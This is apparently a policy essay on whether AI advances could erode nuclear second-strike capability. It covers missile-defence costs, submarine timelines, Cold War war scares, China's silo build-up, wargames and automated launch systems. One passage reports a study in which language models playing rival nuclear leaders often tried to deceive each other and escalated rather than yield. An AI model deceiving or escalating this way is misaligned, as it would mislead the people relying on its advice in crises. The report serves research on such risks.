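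Some of those direct costs are for parts whose makers also employ engineers and lawyers. If parts account for half of direct costs, and AI makes them cheaper in the same proportion, the overall saving rises to between 2.6 and 5 times. Automating the factory's own engineers would add to that. A tenfold saving is conceivable on these figures, but a hundredfold one would probably need much cheaper materials and physical labour, and Pimpale's forecast doesn't assume any progress in robotics.

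Pimpale gives a more detailed estimate in an earlier blog essay, where he expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million. That is still 30 times the price in his illustration. Some of the saving has little to do with AI, since he thinks a company like SpaceX could already build the interceptor for perhaps a quarter of the present price.

Stopping one missile also costs more than the price of one interceptor, because it takes many interceptors. At four interceptors per object, a defence would use 44 against a missile carrying one warhead and ten good decoys. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a space-based defence needs about 780 interceptors in orbit for each missile. The table shows the cost of stopping a single $1 million missile.

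| Price of one interceptor | One interceptor is enough | 44 needed because of decoys | 780 needed in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $440 million | $7.8 billion |
| $1 million | $1 million | $44 million | $780 million |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $4.4 million | $78 million |

Interception costs less than the missile only if the interceptor costs $100,000 and one is enough.

The comparison supports Pimpale's argument better if it includes silos. He estimates that an interceptor's silo costs about $21 million, and expects AI to reduce that very little because most of it goes on materials and manual labour. If a missile silo costs about the same, each new silo-based missile costs $22 million, five times the $4.4 million needed to stop it. A first strike would also raise the threatened state's costs, because if only 5 per cent of its missiles survive, it has to build 20 for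 each one it expects to launch. But the attacker must also pay to find and destroy the other 19, and the threatened state may be able to buy decoys instead, which cost far less than missiles.

### Factories, rockets and tests

In the blog essay, Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each, with half going to the interceptors and half to launching them. The Congressional Budget Office's average of $22 million per interceptor is about a hundred times higher. Pimpale started from a 1988 production estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an orbiting defence that the United States never built. That estimate is roughly $1 million per interceptor in today's money, and he assumes that AI and mass production would reduce it to about $100,000.

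He also assumes that launch prices will fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100. At today's price, launching the interceptors would cost $160 billion. Each weighs about a tonne, so a rocket that could lift 100 tonnes would have to fly 1,000 times, or almost daily for three years. If interceptors last about five years, as the budget office assumes, replacing them would take 200 flights a year.

Pimpale acknowledges that AI is much better suited to designing a cheap interceptor than to making hundreds of thousands of them, because manufacturing depends on skills that factory staff learn by experience and seldom write down. He expects production lines and launches to limit the speed of the work, and allows three to five years to build the missile defences. He estimates that the whole scheme would take two to five years from the time a state has a large enough lead in AI.

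The time needed for building and testing limits how much faster design can shorten such a schedule. Suppose a ten-year programme consists of six years of design followed by four of building and testing. If AI makes design ten times faster, the programme takes 4.6 years, and even instant design would leave four. Pimpale's timetable for software already looks cautious. He expected AI to complete tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but as of late 2026 the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This faster progress in software affects design much more than building and testing.

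The best evidence that AI can bring progress forward by decades comes from work that researchers can do largely on computers. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) calculate that at the rate of progress before 2016, scientists would not have matched the AI program AlphaFold's accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins until the 2070s. AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of known structures, and researchers could check its answers against experiments. A program for finding Chinese submarines would have far fewer examples to learn from, and its answers would be much harder to check.

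### Cheap countermeasures and slow institutions

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that a threatened state doesn't need AI as good as its rival's. Some of its best countermeasures are old and simple, such as netting, decoys and faster launchers.

Pimpale describes how such a contest over mobile launchers might go. The attacker builds a network of radar and camera satellites, and the threatened state covers remote roads with metal mesh and opaque fabric, which takes weeks or months. The attacker then launches satellites that detect engine exhaust seeping through the covers. The threatened state seals the covered roads and filters the air, or switches to electric launchers. By then it has built something like the tunnels that the United States considered for its MX missile and rejected in the 1980s, and its launchers are no longer a cheap way to hide weapons.

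The threatened state therefore has the advantage in the early rounds, because it can put up fabric faster than the attacker can launch satellites. In later rounds, its countermeasures take longer and are more expensive, and an attacker with better AI may develop its next idea sooner. Pimpale thinks this faster cycle would eventually decide the contest. But the attacker can use a lead against launchers only if it is ahead against submarines and silos at the same time.

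Governments also take time to use what their scientists invent. Winter-Levy points out that even if a breakthrough comes overnight, the armed forces have to test it, revise their plans and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the enemy. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries are often conservative about new technology, and that the difficulty of fully checking AI systems is a major obstacle to their use in the American armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) in an interview for the OpenAI study *AI and International Security* that a military that cannot absorb AI is like someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut.

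Slow institutions can also delay the threatened state's response. The Soviet navy took years to adapt when the United States learned to track its submarines, although Winter-Levy thinks the American advantage was never enough for a disarming strike. A government that believes its deterrent is failing has more reason to hurry than one developing an option it may never use, but it has to notice the danger first.

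### The Columbia-class timetable

Generous and colleagues describe defence planning as relying on two clocks, one for weapons programmes and one for science, and say that because of AI the two will no longer run together. The replacement of America's missile submarines shows how slowly weapons programmes move. The navy plans to replace 14 Ohio-class submarines with 12 of the new Columbia class. It bought the first in the 2021 budget year and the second in 2024, and intends to buy the other ten at one a year from 2026 to 2035, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Report to Congress on Navy's Columbia-class Submarine Program 2 October 2025* (2025).

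*USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that delivery of the first Columbia-class submarine slipped from 2027 to 2028, and that at the shipyard's pace in early 2026 the boat would have taken about four more years to finish. Round-the-clock shifts, higher wages and better facilities have since raised the weekly rate of work to nearly two and a half times what it was. The navy still plans the first patrol for around 2030, according to 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Navy's Columbia-Class Submarine Comeback Is Just Getting Started*.

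Each boat should serve for 42 years. If the last takes seven years from purchase to delivery, like the first, it will arrive in about 2042 and retire in about 2084. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The navy would still be waiting for its last boats, which it had designed to hide from far less advanced sensors.

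This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. A century of progress in sensors might not make the ocean transparent. An instrument a thousand times more sensitive to magnetic fields would still detect a submarine from only about ten kilometres away, at best.

A navy can also change how it uses a submarine much faster than it can replace one. Its crews can take different routes, release decoys or stay closer to friendly forces. The long timetable is most worrying if a discovery exposes a weakness in the submarine itself, such as in its hull or reactor. Other parts of the deterrent would be slow to fix too. Generous and colleagues say that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade.

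The attacker also faces delays, because it needs attack submarines as well as sensors, and submarines are slow to build. In July 2026 the US Navy awarded $76.6 billion for five Columbia-class boats and nine Virginia-class attack submarines (Ceder, 2026, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*). Even with an AI breakthrough the next day, the Navy would not have received any of them that year.

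### Advances that a rival can't see

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that AI could undermine their argument if it went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, because threatened states might not adapt in time. Lalwani said this could really change the calculation about deterrence, and that governments should prepare for it even if they think it unlikely. Winter-Levy added that even more gradual progress could leave a country vulnerable for a time if its government was slow or distracted.

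The threatened state's warning time depends on the kind of advance. It would see a rival launching thousands of satellites, covering the seabed with sensors or building a missile defence like Golden Dome, and could start to respond years before the system was ready. But if the rival only wrote a better program for analysing the photographs and intercepted messages it already had, there might be nothing to see. Pruet and colleagues suggest that important discoveries could occur inside a data centre that outsiders can barely observe. They recall that British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, and kept it secret for years before other researchers described it openly.

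Better analysis could help an attacker find flaws in the software of command networks and locate mobile launchers, whose patterns of movement may already be recorded in its archives. It would help less against submarines. It could also improve the software that guides interceptors, but the attacker would still have to build the interceptors. An attacker that relied entirely on hidden advances would therefore have very little defence against the weapons it failed to find.

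An attacker could build a large missile defence in public while keeping its ability to find launchers secret. Its rival would respond to the interceptors, perhaps with more missiles and decoys, without realising that some of the new missiles were easy to find. The rival might protect itself, even without knowing about the secret program, by regularly changing its launchers' routes, hiding places and radio habits, which would make the attacker's old data less useful. However, it would have to start before it had any proof of danger.

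### How long a lead would have to last

In the 2026 blog essay, Pimpale put the American lead over China in AI at about seven months and said it could easily reverse. This is much shorter than the two to five years he allowed for turning a lead into a disarming capability. If the United States took three years to build its new systems and China reached the same level of AI after seven months, China would have 29 months to build countermeasures at the new, lower prices.

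His argument therefore depends on the lead growing. He thinks it might, because a country with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster, and because laboratories may leak fewer secrets once governments treat their work as a matter of national security. If AI progress speeds up, a seven-month lead could also mean a much larger difference in ability, but it would still give the leader only seven months to build ships or launch rockets.

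*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Pimpale's and that of Winter-Levy and Lalwani. It argues that nuclear weapons give a threatened state time, but that this time is useful only if the state has its own advanced AI. In the past, new weapons arrived slowly enough for rivals to adjust. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern ICBM in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been much more tempted to strike.

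China has fewer warheads than Russia, but according to the essay it could probably use its own AI to stay ahead of American efforts to disarm it. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but hardly any AI industry, and could fall steadily behind unless China or another country supplied it with chips and models. Pimpale similarly expects Russia's armed forces to use only openly available models that are several years behind the best. Russia could still hold out for some time with netting, decoys and more warheads, none of which require advanced AI.

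## What states do when they fear being disarmed

The United States, the Soviet Union and China have each feared, at some time in the past fifty years, that a rival was gaining the ability to disarm them. None attacked. They built more weapons, moved them or prepared to fire them sooner. This fits Ellsberg's calculation that a state with no hope of disarming its rival should wait unless an attack looks very likely. Three cases can't show that such fear is safe, though, because historians can study only the crises the world survived.

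### The American window of vulnerability

In the 1970s the Soviet Union replaced many of its silo-based missiles with new ones that carried several warheads each. By the early 1980s two types, the SS-18 and the SS-19, together carried roughly 5,000 warheads. The United States had just over 1,000 missile silos, so the Soviet Union could have aimed two of these warheads at every silo and kept more than half of them in reserve.

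Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who later advised Reagan, warned in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976 that Moscow might profit from such an attack even if many American weapons survived it. The president would still have submarines and some bombers, but submarine missiles were then too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, so the main targets left for retaliation would be cities. Moscow would then use the warheads it had held back to destroy American cities. The president might give in rather than retaliate and invite that response. Reagan made this "window of vulnerability" a theme of his 1980 election campaign.

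The Soviet warheads were real, but American analysts had overestimated their accuracy. In 1985 the CIA lowered its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy, which made it doubtful that the missile could threaten silos. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, studied the papers of a Soviet defence official and argued in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that Soviet missiles could not have threatened the silos as the Americans feared. Even a successful attack on the silos would have left the submarines at sea. Submarines carried about half of America's long-range warheads, and more than half of the submarines were usually at sea, so over 2,000 warheads would have survived.

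The government nevertheless spent years looking for a safe place to base the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. In 1979 President Carter proposed moving 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada. An attacker who did not know which shelters were occupied would have needed 4,600 warheads, nearly as many as the SS-18s and SS-19s carried, to be sure of hitting all 200 missiles. Many people in both states objected, and Reagan dropped the plan in 1981. Congress then refused to pay for his alternative, a tight cluster of silos in Wyoming, where planners hoped the first explosions would wreck the warheads arriving behind them.

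In January 1983 Reagan gave the problem to a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser. The commission reported in April that planners should judge the silos and bombers together, because an attack on one would give warning of an attack on the other. Soviet submarines near the coast could hit bomber bases within about 15 minutes, but the missiles accurate enough to hit silos needed about 30. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the bomber bases would be hit about 15 minutes before the silos, and the president could fire the land-based missiles knowing the attack was real. If it timed them to arrive together, the bombers would have time to take off.

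The commission still recommended putting 100 MX missiles into the existing silos whose vulnerability had caused the alarm. It wanted to show resolve and press Moscow to negotiate. It also proposed a small single-warhead missile, which would be a less tempting target. Congress paid for only 50 MX missiles, and President George H. W. Bush cancelled the small missile in 1992.

After a decade of worry about exposed silos, the United States had put 500 warheads with improved accuracy into them. This gave Soviet planners more reason to fear an American first strike and a more valuable target if they struck first. Concern about the "window of vulnerability" faded mainly because the commission had analysed the problem differently. Some of the people who warned about the window also wanted the MX missile for other reasons, such as threatening Soviet silos, so it is hard to say how much of the spending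 came from fear.

### Soviet fears of decapitation

Soviet leaders feared that a decapitation strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. They became more worried when NATO decided in 1979 to put 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet officials thought these could reach Moscow in under ten minutes. The United States replied that Moscow was out of range, but Soviet planners had little reason to believe this.

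In 1981 the KGB, then under Yuri Andropov, and Soviet military intelligence began Operation RYAN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"). Officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing to strike, such as lights burning late in defence ministries or unusual blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because their superiors in Moscow had asked for them, and those superiors then treated the reports as evidence.

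The KGB also had a computer model, described in a secret 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of data into one figure for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The KGB considered the country safe at 60 or above. If the figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee Soviet security. By 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to 45.

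Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that the Soviets fed the model selective data, which tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. The model also measured Soviet strength relative to the United States, which is a poor guide to whether the Americans intended to attack. A slowing Soviet economy could lower the figure even if the Americans did nothing. A modern system could process far more data and still make this mistake.

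#### The dispute over Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the procedures for ordering the use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet air force put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, apparently with nuclear bombs aboard a few. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed the activity but advised against raising the Western alert level. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". It thought Perroots's choice was lucky, since he did not know how frightened Soviet leaders might be.

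Others think the danger was much smaller. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Soviet allies, argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYAN was still at an early stage.

The evidence that Soviet forces went on alert is much stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders panicked. Commanders can load bombs as a precaution while their leaders think war unlikely. But the Warsaw and Prague archives may not record what a few ailing leaders in Moscow feared, and nobody has published enough of the Soviet leadership's own papers to settle the matter. Even if the alert was only a precaution, a Western alert in response might have given Soviet commanders a better reason for theirs.

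No released record shows that Reagan planned a surprise attack. The fear of decapitation was better founded, because American policy since 1980 had called for the ability to strike the Soviet leadership and its command posts.

#### Why the Soviet Union built Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system was designed to pass launch authority to a bunker crew if the leadership stopped responding. It went through a major test in November 1984 and entered service early the next year. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later told *Wired* that it also restrained Soviet leaders. After an ambiguous warning, they could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the warning proved true.

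In Ellsberg's terms, Perimeter raised the Soviet Union's critical risk by making it less disastrous to be struck first. In the earlier example, such a system would move the weaker state's critical risk from 0.63 back towards 0.95. But Moscow kept Perimeter secret until after the Cold War, so it can have done little to deter Americans who thought decapitation would work.

### China's new silos

The Pentagon estimated that China's nuclear stockpile was in the low 200s of warheads in 2020. China's leaders had to consider a much larger American arsenal, accurate conventional missiles and missile defences that might stop any Chinese weapons that survived a first strike. *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian summary of the *New York Times* review of Chinese studies, reports that Xi Jinping began expanding the arsenal about a decade ago so that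 enough weapons would survive such a strike.

Work on China's three new silo fields began in March 2020, before most of the recent AI advances that now worry Chinese researchers, which weakens any claim that AI caused the build-up. AI may still be a reason to continue it. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst quoted by La Nouvelle Tribune, thinks China now expects AI to make it much harder for its missiles to survive.

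China's fear of complete disarmament was probably exaggerated even when its arsenal was small. Kristensen and colleagues think no attacker could stop China from retaliating with at least some of the missiles it keeps in tunnels across its mountains.

#### What China has built

China's new missile silo fields hold 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. They lie deeper inside the country than nearly all its older long-range missile bases and, according to Kristensen and colleagues, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. This suggests that Beijing wanted protection from conventional as well as nuclear attack. The silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would probably need at least one warhead for each.

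The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the latest official American estimate, puts China's nuclear stockpile in the low 600s through 2024. Production had slowed, but the Pentagon kept its forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The report also describes progress towards an "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese version of launch on warning. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an incoming ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can then confirm the warning. In December 2024 Chinese forces launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as they would have to in order to empty the silos before an attack arrived.

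Missile crews have also practised acting at short notice. In a 2021 exercise that Kristensen and colleagues describe, umpires told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. It is unclear from the published account whether the missiles were nuclear.

Corruption has complicated these plans. In early 2024 American intelligence reportedly found that the lids on some silos would not open properly. That spring, satellite photographs showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to protect repair work. Xi has since removed many senior officers, including leaders of the missile force. Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him less likely to let the military hold warheads in peacetime. Launch on warning would require him to do that, so his distrust of his officers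 may be slowing the change.

#### Rival explanations

China's warhead numbers do not yet support the belief of some American officials that it wants nuclear parity with the United States. The Pentagon once projected that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035, but has left that figure out of its last three annual assessments. Even 1,500 would be less than half the American stockpile. Earlier forecasts were too high. A Defense Intelligence Agency study in 1984 projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and another in 1999 projected over 460 by 2020, about twice the Pentagon's eventual estimate for that year.

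The Pentagon currently believes that Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to discourage other countries from intervening in a conventional war, for example over Taiwan. Zhang (2026) offers an explanation in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, arguing from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size and shape of China's force have depended on who its leaders consider their main adversary. A force built against the Soviet Union would have to change once the United States became the main adversary.

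These explanations are compatible, because a force that can survive an American attack also makes America more cautious about a war over Taiwan. The evidence for launch on warning is ambiguous too. Kristensen and colleagues point out that satellites and quick-firing missiles could also help China disperse its weapons and fire them quickly in a crisis, even if it had no standing plan to launch on a warning alone.

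How much plutonium China produces and how many of its silos it fills should help show whether it is building a force for survival or for parity. An independent panel estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, enough for roughly 1,000 warheads. If China makes much more and fills most of its silos, survival alone will explain the buildup less convincingly. If it leaves many silos empty, those are more likely to be decoys.

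### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

In the historical cases, we cannot separate fear of being disarmed from everything else that was going on. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tried to isolate that fear with a wargame played by 580 people in 115 teams. About 71 per cent of the players were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about one in six was an expert on nuclear weapons.

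Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told other teams that the enemy had such a weapon to use against them. For the remaining teams, either both sides had the weapon or neither did.

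| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| It could disable the enemy's command, and the enemy could disable its own | 38% | 11% |
| Only it could disable the enemy's command | 41% | 21% |
| Only the enemy could disable its command | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side could disable the other's command | 28% | 0% |

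No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, teams that were vulnerable but had no cyber weapon were the least likely to go on nuclear alert, while almost 90 per cent of teams with a cyber weapon did. Many vulnerable players said their weakness had made them more careful, and some doubted that their own weapons would work.

The ability to disable an enemy was more dangerous. In the second crisis, 82 per cent of the teams with only a cyber weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a vulnerability. More than 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon planned a cyber attack anyway. Players often combined cyber attacks with air strikes or special forces raids on the enemy's nuclear weapons. They were more confident in their own cyber weapon than worried about the enemy's, although the researchers had described both in almost the same words.

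This is partly consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a disarming capability lowered its owner's critical risk from 0.95 to 0.14, while fear lowered the weaker state's critical risk only to 0.63. It doesn't support the idea that frightened states rush to put their forces on alert.

The nuclear-use figures come from few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 and 11 per cent are about six teams and three, a difference that could easily be chance. But all of these teams had the cyber weapon. If nine teams had used nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to it, the chance that all nine had it would have been less than one in 500.

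The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more effective than a real one would probably be. The teams also had no live opponent, so nobody could answer one alert with another, and the game could not test the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. Its results are better evidence of how a leader would first react than of how a crisis would end.

Some vulnerable teams responded in ways that could cause a war by accident. One gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the enemy it had done so. Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch by itself if the enemy used nuclear weapons or the country lost the war.

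### Would a threat from a machine be more believable?

Those teams hoped that taking decisions away from leaders would deter their enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested a related idea with British legislators and members of the public. A leader who threatens nuclear war may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. The threat might be more believable if a computer controls the launch, because a computer would not hold back for that reason unless someone had programmed it to.

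Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people keep control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack, and Western intelligence confirms that the system is on.

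In the first experiment, 800 members of the public each read one version. Those who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, used milder wording and did not say that a computer would make the final decision. The automatic threat was still more believable, but the effect on willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

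The 117 members of Parliament read both versions, in random order. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both, and did not think accidents significantly more likely with automation. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automatic threat, though the difference on the full seven-point scale was only 0.18. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was in control, or may have found it easier to justify backing down.

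The results give a government only a weak reason to think automation would help it coerce others. They also apply only if the other side believes the system is real, which the experiments assumed. The scenario is about blackmail, not fear of being disarmed, but the two are hard to separate in practice. The same researchers' *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls Perimeter a fundamentally defensive system and notes that some American writers want one for the United States. A rival would have trouble distinguishing a system that guarantees retaliation from one that its owner could later use for threats.

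### What simulations with language models can add

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human players with three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Some games included fear of a first strike. The models often tried to deceive each other. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to give way or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare.

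These results can't show what human leaders would do. The models had no cities or families to lose. They also had no colleagues to overrule them, whereas one team in Schneider's game overruled a player who wanted to use nuclear weapons. Small changes in the set-up, such as adding a deadline, also had large effects. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Payne himself argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning. The results are more relevant to what an AI adviser might recommend, though newer models may behave differently.

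### How each response could start a war by mistake

#### Larger arsenals

Building more weapons is slow, but it puts the least pressure on leaders during a crisis. If 5 per cent of an arsenal survives an attack, a state with 200 warheads has ten left, while a state with 1,000 has 50 without its leaders having to decide any faster. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger force could make Chinese leaders less worried about its survival and therefore less likely to overreact.

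More weapons mean more chances for an accident in storage or transport, but the greater danger is how the rival might react. With 1,000 warheads, China would in principle have enough to aim two at each of America's 450 ICBM silos, about 50 of which are empty. To do so, it would need far more warheads on accurate long-range missiles than it has today, since it now assigns about 100 to regional missiles alone. American planners could still conclude that they faced a new window of vulnerability, and prepare to launch their own missiles sooner.

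#### Dispersal

Dispersal protects weapons by making them harder to find or to destroy all at once. In the 1960s the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain in 1966, and another crashed in Greenland in 1968. In both accidents, conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The flights ended after the second crash.

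Mobile launchers and submarines avoid some of these dangers, but a launcher on the road is more exposed to accidents and theft than one in a guarded base. If China dispersed its forces in a crisis, it would also have to take warheads out of storage and fit them to missiles, which American analysts might mistake for preparations to attack.

#### Faster launch

Launch on warning lets a state fire its silo-based missiles before they are destroyed, if leaders recognise the attack in time, but it can turn a false alarm into a war. On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack. The American system had also failed in November 1979, when a training scenario got into the warning computers and appeared on the screens as a large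 Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of one.

How often such errors lead to war depends on how carefully people check them. Suppose a system produces one convincing false alarm a year. If leaders would mistake one in 1,000 for a real attack, the chance of a mistaken launch over 30 years is about 3 per cent. If they have less time and mistake one in 100, the chance rises to about 26 per cent.

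AI could reduce the number of false alarms, but automation bias might lead the next officer in Petrov's position to trust the machine. According to the Bulgarian summary, Chinese researchers worry that their commanders could rely too heavily on automated assessments. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the *New York Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to make them.

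China has had strong protection against a mistaken launch because it stores most of its warheads away from its missiles and so cannot launch them in response to a false alarm. If it loads warheads into its silos so that it can launch on warning, it will give up that protection while it is still learning how often its new satellites and radars are wrong.

#### Delegated authority

If commanders already have permission to retaliate, killing the leadership or cutting its communications will not stop them. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated the authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. But each additional person with this authority increases the chance that someone will misjudge the situation. If 20 commanders have it, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of launching wrongly in a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 2 per cent.

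The conditions for retaliating matter as much as the number of people who can order it. A British submarine commander opens the letter of last resort only after concluding that the country has been destroyed. The team in Schneider's game told its commanders to retaliate for an attack on the command network. That condition is much easier to meet, and a software fault or an ordinary act of espionage could look like such an attack.

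Schneider (2026) argues that a command network with a few highly centralised points gives an enemy an incentive to escalate deliberately, while complicated networks that also serve other purposes make accidental or unintended nuclear use more likely. Spreading authority and connections more widely could therefore discourage a planned attack but increase the risk of accidental or unintended use.

#### Automation

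An automatic system can retaliate even if every leader is dead and no commander is willing to act, but it also removes the person who might notice a mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but there would be no comparable recovery from a nuclear launch. A system that uses machine learning would have almost no real data on nuclear war to learn from, and its errors can be harder to trace than those of a system with fixed rules. Hackers might also trigger an automatic system or switch it off.

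How dangerous a system is depends greatly on what triggers it. Perimeter's bunker crew reportedly received authority only after the system had been activated, there were signs of nuclear explosions, and the General Staff had gone silent. If each condition had a one in 100 chance of appearing true by mistake, and the mistakes were unrelated, all three would appear true together one time in a million. The real risk would be higher because a single power failure could disable both sensors and telephones, but waiting for explosions is still much safer than reacting to a radar warning.

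The fictional Russian system in the experiments would launch as soon as its sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. A flock of birds or a stray airliner might trigger a launch if the software misidentified it. A rival usually cannot find out which kind of system it faces. SIPRI describes growing uncertainty about how far states are integrating AI into nuclear command. A government that keeps its software secret to protect it from hackers also prevents rivals from checking that the software is safe.

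## Ways to keep retaliation secure and reduce the incentive to strike

### Protection that needs no agreement

A government can make its retaliation more secure without anyone else's consent, and the cheapest place to start may be its nuclear command software. A rival's AI might find flaws there that nobody has noticed. The government can look for them first by having its own teams attack the system, a practice called red-teaming. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a common American standard for testing any AI used in nuclear systems. Testers would measure how often a program invents false information, try known attacks on it, and watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure.

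If a command network has 100 serious flaws and an audit finds and fixes 90, an attacker whose search is equally good but works differently would still find about nine of the other ten, and might need only one. If the auditor uses the same kind of AI as the attacker, it will probably find many of the same flaws, leaving far fewer for the attacker to exploit. Audits therefore protect a state near the front in AI better than one that is years behind. Generous and colleagues raise the harder problem that there may be no credible way to modify present systems to remove the weaknesses AI finds.

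Testing would cost little compared with renewing America's nuclear forces, which the memo estimates will cost at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. Lack of attention may be a bigger obstacle than cost. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon, though work on the cybersecurity of command systems continues.

Herbert Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher, considers AI less risky in nuclear work when little is at stake, people have time to review its output, and operators can isolate it if it fails. Early warning does not meet the first two conditions, since leaders have only minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack is real. Yet Chris McGuire, a former American arms control official, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI would be hugely beneficial for early warning. A government could run a new warning program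 alongside the old one for several years before relying on it.

Having more than one kind of nuclear weapon guards against weaknesses that an audit misses. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has secretly learned to find its submarines. If it also has mobile missiles, with an independent 10 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that both are vulnerable is 1 per cent. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance of a breakthrough that defeats both, such as a way to block the orders sent to either, the chance that both are vulnerable rises to about 6 per cent. A second kind of weapon therefore adds much more protection if it has its own communications.

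New submarines and missiles cost tens of billions of dollars and can take more than a decade to enter service. A rival may also see them as a threat, as Moscow had reason to see the accurate MX missile. Decoys are cheaper and don't threaten anyone. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, suggests underwater drones that change their sound and other signatures to imitate missile submarines.

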